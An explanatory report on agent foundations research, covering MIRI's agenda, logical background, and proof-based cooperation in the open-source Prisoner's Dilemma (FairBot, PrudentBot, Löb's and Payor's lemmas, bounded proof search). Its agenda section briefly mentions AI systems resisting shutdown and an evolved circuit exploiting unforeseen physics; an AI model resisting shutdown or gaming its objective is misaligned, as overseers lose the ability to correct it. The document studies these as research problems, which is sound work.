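# What agent foundations research proved, and what its results were used for

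## What agent foundations research set out to do, and how its results can be checked

Agent foundations is mathematical research that seeks to define idealised reasoning and decision-making agents and prove results about them. In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions, and it is nearly always a computer program. The program is idealised mostly in having far more time and memory than any real machine. In other respects the models are more realistic than the textbook ones. The program may be uncertain about the results of its own calculations, it may be part of the world it reasons about, and it may meet other programs whose source code it can read.

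Most of the work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Some of it produced precisely stated theorems or algorithms, whose correctness others can confirm even if they don't share the researchers' aims or believe superintelligence is possible.

### The agenda

Soares and Fallenstein set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They worried that a system more capable than its designers might find plans the designers never thought of, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. They illustrated this with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and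 amplified signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding as well as tests. Part of it would explain why a particular system should be expected to do its job, and had to wait until someone built the system. The other part was an exact statement of what the job is, and work on that could begin at once. They took computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible games. The tree is far too large to search in full, but the ideal player defines what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent ideal for intelligence in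 general.

In his 2017 talk *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*, Andrew Critch made a similar comparison with partially observable Markov decision processes, the mathematical model of the problem that most reinforcement-learning algorithms are meant to solve. On either comparison, the theorems are specifications, not designs for the parts of a working AI.

Four problems take up the largest part of the agenda.

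The problem of realistic world-models starts from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Solomonoff described a predictor that receives a sequence of bits from outside, considers every computable process that could be producing them, and gives simpler processes more weight. This specifies the possible worlds, their initial probabilities, and how to score the predictor, but it puts the predictor outside the world. For an agent that is part of its environment, only worlds that contain the agent are possible, and nobody knew how to describe that set or what should count as simple within it. It is also difficult to define goals that still apply when the agent's model changes. If a designer defines "diamond" as an arrangement of atoms, and the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, there has to be a way to identify the atoms in the new model.

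The hard part of decision theory is defining what "would happen if" an agent took a given action. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so to compare it with the others, the program must evaluate situations in which it does something it does not actually do. The problem is clearest when the program faces an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's action fixed while varying the program's own, although the two cannot differ. It is simple enough to account for this with an exact copy, but much less clear how to treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

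Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π, which someone may be unsure of only because they haven't calculated it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of the sum.

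The last of the four is about successors. An AI system might rewrite itself or build a more capable one, and the outcome then depends on how well the original reasoned about the new system. The original cannot work out in advance everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which Soares and Fallenstein called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

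The rest of the agenda dealt with agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes (for instance by not resisting shutdown) and with how a machine might learn what people value. Two pieces of work by people associated with MIRI are closer to these topics, and this report uses them as a comparison. One is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from among its better options instead of taking the best one. The other is David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

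### Why these problems, and how much of the work became mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that seemed open to immediate progress, that few others were studying, that related specifically to alignment, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

They conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty struck some people as generic AI theory, and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. They answered that poorly understood heuristics might well be enough to build a very capable system but were unlikely to be enough to align it. The case for the theory depends heavily on that claim, because someone who expects training and testing to produce well-behaved systems has much less reason to want the theory. Critch addressed that expectation in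 his talk, arguing that any system that faces large changes of context between testing and deployment is much easier to align with a clear mathematical model of how it reasons.

Other arguments for the work depend less on superintelligence. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) noted that software can already read other software's code, much as one company can read another's bylaws, and that game theory is poorly suited to analyzing such interactions. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) compared studying very simple cases to how Thomas Schelling began his work on nuclear deterrence with small invented games.

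Most of the programme's work was conceptual. It named problems, distinguished them from related ones, and showed why obvious solutions fail. The agenda itself contains fourteen "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem", all of them open, and no theorems. It cites one encouraging result, a proof from the same year that certain programs can cooperate safely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2017 Critch listed three strands of theorems as the highlights of the previous two years: reflective oracles, cooperation between programs with bounded resources, and logical induction. He had not expected logical induction to be solved for at least another decade, and he hoped the same approach might work on the problem of "what would happen if".

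In 2024 MIRI announced that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly to be likely to succeed in time. Its *Research* page now describes such work as a fairly small part of its activities. As part of this change in strategy, MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, as team member Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

### The logic and game theory behind the results

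A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both explicit enough that a machine can check whether a given list of formulas is a proof. The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, PA has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be numbered, so a sentence about numbers can encode "this program outputs 1" or "PA proves P". Logicians write the latter as □P.

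A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that 0 is not 1, but it cannot prove that PA contains no proof of "0 = 1". PA cannot prove that any other statement is unprovable in PA either, since a system with even one unprovable statement is consistent. A program that acts on proofs therefore cannot establish, within PA, that another program's unlimited search for a PA proof will fail.

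One can always add the missing statement as a new axiom. The system PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent; PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on upwards. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made use of this tower. No level of it can vouch for itself, however, and here the problem of successors becomes a mathematical one. An agent that trusts only formal proofs would like to argue that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. It cannot prove the middle step. (Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's and the main tool of the next section, sharpens the obstacle.)

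A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. A function is limit-computable, which is a weaker condition, if some program produces a series of answers that converge on the right one, without indicating how close they are. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) described this as an anytime algorithm, one that a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But one can run the program in question step by step, answering "no" while it runs and "yes" once it has stopped. For every program this answer is eventually right and stays right, but while it is still "no", the user cannot tell whether it is final.

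From game theory the results need one game above all. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without a binding agreement, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs used from here on (the first number goes to the row player), it looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. The numbers vary between papers (Critch's 2016 paper uses 3, 2, 1 and 0), but the argument depends only on their order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains.

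Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Some games have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser could always have won by switching. The equilibrium is for both to pick at random with equal chances. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players can randomise.

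His proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, as do several results discussed later. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has one, in any finite number of dimensions. This is easy to see in one dimension. If a continuous function f maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(x) = x.

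Fixed points matter here because they represent predictions that remain true after everyone has heard them. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability x that a beach will be crowded, and its readers all go if x is below one half and all stay at home if x is above. Any forecast above or below one half is then wrong. If the forecast is exactly one half, suppose the readers decide by tossing coins, which may have any odds. With even odds, the forecast is correct. Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem covers cases like this, where a range of permitted responses with no gaps replaces a sudden jump. Neither theorem provides an efficient way to find the fixed point, which is one reason a result can prove that an object exists without showing whether anyone could compute it.

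### Correctness, fit and use

Each result raises three separate questions: whether the theorem is correct, whether it captures the informal problem its authors had in mind, and whether anyone used it.

A theorem's correctness at first rests on a proof that only its authors have checked. Peer review adds readers with no stake in the result, but they read much more closely at some venues than at others, whether workshops or logic journals, and few referees verify every line. An independent proof, in which other people reach the same theorem by a different argument, is stronger evidence because the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both. It can be hard to tell how independent a second proof is. Leike and two colleagues, for example, gave a second proof that reflective oracles exist, this one constructive, but two of the three had co-written the original paper, and one step of the new proof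 relies on the original theorem.

The strongest check uses a proof checker such as Lean, in which a small trusted program verifies every step. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Software that calculates examples provides a weaker check. Barasz and colleagues reported that two of them had written software that works out how their agents act towards one another. Such software would catch a mistake about a particular pair of agents, but it does not verify a general proof.

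Checking a proof cannot settle whether a result fits the problem it was meant to solve. Solomonoff's theory is sound mathematics, but Soares and Fallenstein objected that it solves the problem for an agent outside the world. Garrabrant and colleagues remarked that it was not even clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty, so researchers had listed properties that a good reasoner should have. Such lists can be too demanding. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no program can even approximate it.

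This report distinguishes four kinds of use, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a paper proves that two thermostats sharing a boiler will settle down if each follows a certain waiting rule. A later proof that covers any number of thermostats would be an *extension*, a theorem that builds on an earlier one. If engineers tried the rule on warehouse robots that jam in doorways, and credited the theorem, that would be *borrowing*, the use of an idea in an experiment or algorithm with the source named. If a firm's delivery drones came to wait in the same way through trial and error, and nobody there had heard of the theorem, that would be *resemblance*, a similarity with no documented link to the earlier result. The resemblance may suggest that the rule was a good idea, but the theorem would deserve no credit for the drones. *Adoption* would mean that developers of machine-learning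 systems regularly apply the rule when training, evaluating or deploying them.

A passing citation in an introduction does not count as any of these. Calling something a resemblance is also a judgment based on the available evidence, and a newly found letter or acknowledgement could show that it was borrowing.

The results, with their places of publication, are these. A preprint is a paper that its authors post themselves, without referees.

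| Result | Authors | Year and place |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by proof | Barasz and colleagues | 2014, preprint |
| Cooperation with limited proof search | Critch | 2016, preprint; 2019, *Journal of Symbolic Logic* |
| Reflective oracles | Fallenstein and colleagues | 2015, conference on Logic, Rationality and Interaction; extended preprint |
| Grain of truth | Leike and colleagues | 2016, conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence |
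| Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues | 2016, preprint; 2017, short version at the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge |
| Quantilizers | Taylor | 2016, workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence |
| Classification of Goodhart's law | Manheim and Garrabrant | 2018, preprint |

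## Cooperation by proof in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players choose their actions directly. Other outcomes can also be equilibria if each player instead submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a combination of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

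In his main example, a program compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. This relies on a point he traced to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 0. Neither player can do better by switching, so the two programs cooperate even though the game is played once and nobody enforces an agreement.

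Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credited J. V. Howard with introducing the idea, which is older than its name, in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it. R. Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984. Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, players can reach any payoffs that some combination of (possibly randomised) strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. Each program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for any player who submits a different program. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

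### Why exact copies are not enough

Barasz and colleagues called the copy-matching program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique, the exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots that differ only by a comment in the code would defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, that the two original programs would also have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

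A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate every one of them. The program could instead run its opponent's code and copy what it does, but if the opponent does the same, the two simulate each other forever. (Later programs avoid this by cooperating outright with a small probability at each step, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes.) Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine from an unfamiliar opponent's code whether to cooperate with it.

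### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Their solution, developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, is to prove something about the opponent instead of running it. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. This version of FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it searches.

What FairBot does against another FairBot is not obvious. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection with no proof on either side. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft that they cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission. It uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P standing for "PA proves P", and the arrow for "if … then", the theorem is:

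> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the implication seems harmless for any P. When P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same limit stops an agent that trusts only PA proofs from proving that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

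The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about □. If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can carry out. PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. And PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact expressed inside PA. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences then supplies a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

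1. □L → □(□L → P), because L implies □L → P.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1, by moving the box inwards.
3. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, because PA has just proved L.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Now take two FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves:

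1. □B → A and □A → B. This is just what the two programs' code does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So a proof of B exists, the first FairBot's search finds it, and that FairBot cooperates. The same goes for the second.

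The argument is not circular, because no line assumes that either program cooperates. Line 4 is only a conditional that follows from the code. Neither program waits for the other to move, because whether PA contains a proof of B is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on running them. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, so both programs cooperate. This rules out the possibility that neither proof exists and both defect.

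The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs each defect when they prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, they will defect against each other. The proof is the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot's designers chose cooperation as the action that needs a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists. The result therefore doesn't show that mutual understanding favours cooperation in general.

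An agent is exploitable if some opponent can defect while the agent cooperates, leaving the agent with −1. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate, so no opponent can get 3 from FairBot. A pair of FairBots, each earning 2, is therefore a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as their systems share a common core that can carry out the argument above. Barasz and colleagues gave the example of a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. It still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. But the first FairBot can be exploited because its added axiom is false. Against an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, it would prove that the opponent cooperates, and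 would therefore cooperate while the opponent defected.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where defecting would get 3. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a mistake and gave a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The cold virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital, but it reliably doesn't. This can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Many things can be described as players even though their behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone predicts about them.

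Their improved agent, PrudentBot, runs two checks on its opponent and cooperates only if both succeed:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The first check makes PrudentBot as unexploitable as FairBot. The second is meant to detect opponents that would cooperate no matter what. It uses a stronger proof system, without which PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself. The reason is easier to see with a systematic way of working out how these programs play against each other.

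### Modal agents, and how to decide their matches

Both bots belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues called modal agents. Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z", and ⊥ for a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1. An agent X is modal if there are a formula φ and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

> X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where φ uses only "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, and every mention of what Z does is inside a □. (The double arrow means "if and only if".) In other words, a modal agent responds only to what is provable about its opponent's actions towards itself and towards some simpler agents. FairBot needs no simpler agents, because FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot). PrudentBot refers to DefectBot:

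> PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) and □(not □⊥ → not Z(DefectBot)).

The second half expresses provability in PA+1, because a proof in PA+1 is a PA proof that may assume "not □⊥", which states that PA is consistent. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave the same way, while CliqueBot distinguishes opponents by their source code.

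There is a general method for deciding what any two modal agents will do to each other, which is impossible for arbitrary programs. Sentences built from □ in this way obey a system called Gödel–Löb provability logic, which has Löb's theorem as an axiom. A theorem about this logic guarantees that the two agents' formulas, substituted into each other, have a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The solution contains only ⊥, boxes and the ordinary connectives, with no reference to either agent.

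We can find out whether it is true by a calculation in stages, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, □A counts as true if A was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every boxed sentence counts as true there, even □⊥, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. Since each agent's action depends only on boxed sentences, the actions at any stage follow from those at earlier stages. A boxed sentence that becomes false stays false, so it can change only once, and after finitely many stages nothing changes. If PA is sound, an agent's final action in this calculation is the one it takes in the actual match. LaVictoire and colleagues reported that their software computes such matches efficiently.

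**FairBot against FairBot.** Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's definition gives p ↔ □p. At stage 0, □p is true because there is no earlier stage at which FairBot could have defected, so p is true. At every later stage, p has been true at all earlier stages, so □p and p are true again. The solution for p is therefore "true", and both programs cooperate and get 2. Löb's theorem gives the same result.

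FairBot defects against DefectBot, and both get 0. DefectBot never cooperates, so "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to ⊥, and FairBot cooperates if and only if □⊥. The formula □⊥ is true at stage 0 but false at every later stage, because ⊥ is false at stage 0. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because FairBot would cooperate with any opponent if PA were inconsistent, so the proof would also show that PA is consistent. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects.

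**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** PrudentBot's first check succeeds because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The second check succeeds only if PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA disproves this from the code, so the condition becomes □(not □⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥. This is true at stage 0, as every boxed statement is. It is true at stage 1 because □⊥ was true at stage 0, and false at stage 2 because □⊥ was false at stage 1. PrudentBot settles on defection and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets −1. PA+1 is too weak to prove this outcome, but PA+2 can prove it.

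| Match | Condition for cooperating | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | p ↔ □p | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

The match between FairBot and DefectBot explains why PrudentBot needs PA+1. Suppose PrudentBot made both of its checks in PA. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and no such proof exists if PA is consistent. It would also fail to cooperate with a copy of itself, because this weaker PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates with DefectBot if PA is inconsistent. Oesterheld (2022) made the general point in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that, without assuming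 that PA is consistent, one cannot prove that agents of this kind ever fail to cooperate. Making both checks in PA+1 would leave the same problem, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency.

With the checks split between the two systems, the second check succeeds against FairBot and against another PrudentBot. Against either opponent, PrudentBot therefore cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as before.

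PrudentBot still defects against some opponents that it could safely cooperate with. A comment on the post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with itself and no opponent can exploit it, but PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the agent defects against DefectBot. Making PrudentBot's second check in PA+2 would fix this case. Barasz and colleagues had noted that using a higher level of the PA+n hierarchy for that check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe.

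They proved that a modal agent must test its opponent against a third party if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X refers to no other agents, so that its formula is φ(Z(X)), where Z(X) means that the opponent Z cooperates with X. Suppose also that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, since FairBot cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. X therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because in both cases φ receives a sentence that PA proves, so X must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

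Oesterheld later tested the claim of robustness by asking whether programs built on different principles would cooperate with each other. He proved that four programs cooperate in every pairing, and that every pairing is an equilibrium. The four are FairBot, a version of PrudentBot adapted to opponents that act at random, a third proof-based program, and a program that mostly simulates its opponent. For this to hold, the PrudentBot variant has to tolerate the simulator's small chance of cooperating with DefectBot. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

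### A shorter proof

In 2023 Andrew Critch published *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which reaches cooperation by a different route. It relies on a lemma by James Payor:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The whole proof takes six lines, each provable in PA:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by boxing both sides of line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
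4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because PA has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a specially constructed sentence L, because x already has the self-referring structure that the argument needs. It also doesn't use the fact that □A implies □□A. Critch estimated that proving cooperation this way takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen if one starts by proving Löb's theorem.

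He applied the lemma to groups, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates". In a companion post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch read □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Each member cooperates if it verifies that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Together, the members' rules supply line 3, so everyone cooperates. If each member instead tried to prove directly that the others cooperate, they would all still cooperate, but the proof would have to deal with what A can prove about what B can prove about C. Payor described his idea as looking at what the opponent is thinking while assuming that, whenever it checks whether you cooperate, it finds that you do.

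For agents that reason by PA proofs, the simplification changes the argument but not the behaviour. By Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so an agent that requires a proof of □x → x acts the same as one that requires a proof of x. In March 2026 the post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a "Payorian FairBot" as a more promising agent than the original, partly because one can prove that it cooperates by looking two levels deep into the players' reasoning about each other instead of four. A follow-up by the same author in July, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, reported that the two agents are the same.

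The two results might still differ in how well they apply to uncertain agents. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) observed that Löb's theorem has no good counterpart for probabilities. In PA, a proof of "if x is provable, then x" always yields a proof of x, but someone can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma looked easier to adapt to probabilities, although the post did not derive a decision procedure from it.

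### What the theorems leave out

Barasz and colleagues hoped to define a sense in which PrudentBot was the best program, but found that most natural definitions of "best" fail. No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the contest to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. Their TrollBot cooperates only with agents that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so an agent can get TrollBot's cooperation only if it will take −1 against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

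WaitFairBot poses a further obstacle, one that doesn't involve spite. It acts like DefectBot for the first several stages of the calculation, then like FairBot. An opponent that defects against DefectBot may already have settled on defection by then, in which case the two never cooperate. Barasz and colleagues stated that a long enough wait has this effect on every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, though they only outlined the proof. They considered PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they couldn't turn that judgment into a theorem. A commenter on *Modal combat*, Arbital's explanatory article about these agents, doubted that any deeply useful notion of the best modal agent exists, and described the framework as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory that was no longer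 essential to MIRI's research.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually easy in one respect, because it has a single obvious outcome to cooperate on. In a game with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to prove, and the theorems don't cover that bargaining. Barasz and colleagues listed this as an open problem, along with games for three or more players, where any two might agree to split a prize and leave the third with nothing.

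To the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, they answered "In a word, no, not yet." Each player needs a perfectly reliable copy of the other's source code, and they wrote that people's ability to read each other's minds is only slightly analogous to this. They didn't consider the application to governments and companies straightforward either, though these may come closer. They claimed that a decision theory that gets these cases right is possible, not that it is practical.

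No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, so FairBot as defined above is not a program. When no proof exists, its unlimited search never ends and it never defects. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore described their agents as consulting an oracle that answers questions about provability. Both they and Barasz and colleagues said that versions with a limit on proof length would work given the right parameters, because logicians already knew of bounded forms of Löb's theorem, but they did not work out the details. Critch later worked them out for FairBot, and part of his result has since been checked in Lean. For PrudentBot, the choice of which proofs to search matters more, and in 2022 Oesterheld still listed it as an open problem.

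## Cooperation with limited proof search, and its computer-checked proofs

A version of FairBot that a computer could run has to stop searching at some point, so Critch gave it a limit, k. The program checks whether any string of up to k characters is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Later papers call this program DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

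Löb's theorem alone doesn't show what two DupocBots do, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that the proof is short enough for them to find. Raising the limit on proof length might not help, because the limit is part of each program's code, so a higher limit makes a different pair of programs and a different statement to prove. However high the limit, the shortest proof might be slightly too long, and then both programs would defect.

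Most people expect defection. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason at first. Critch and colleagues later asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% predicted defection.

### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Write □[n] P for "P has a proof of at most n characters" in some fixed proof system. Critch's theorem is about a statement p(k) that mentions a number k, and a budget f(k) that grows with k:

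> If the system proves "for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold such that the system proves, in a single proof, that p(k) holds for every k above the threshold.

The proof system must be able to describe any computable function, use abbreviations, and write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does. Logicians traditionally write 5 as "the successor of the successor of …", which takes more than k characters for the number k, so k would not fit in a proof within DupocBot(k)'s length limit.

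The function f(k) must also grow fast enough to allow for checking proofs inside the system. If verifying an n-character proof takes a further proof of up to E(n) characters, then f(k) must eventually outgrow E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. Critch argued that E(n) should be roughly proportional to n in practical proof checkers, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

The proof follows Löb's, with a budget for each step. Choose two smaller budgets g and h, with g < h < f (all three depend on k). Let L(k) be a sentence that the system proves equivalent to □[g] L(k) → p(k). For every large enough k, the system proves:

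1. □[g] L(k) → (□[h] □[g] L(k) → □[f] p(k)). Joining the two proofs costs g + h characters plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f.
2. □[f] p(k) → p(k), by assumption.
3. □[g] L(k) → □[h] □[g] L(k), because checking a proof of g characters takes at most E(g), which is less than h.
4. □[g] L(k) → p(k), from lines 1 to 3. This is equivalent to L(k).
5. □[g] L(k), because lines 1 to 4 have just proved L(k) and the proof fits in g characters.
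6. p(k), from lines 4 and 5.

Line 5 needs care. Lines 1 to 4 are a single argument covering all large k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the roughly log k characters needed to write k down. The budget g grows faster than log k, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

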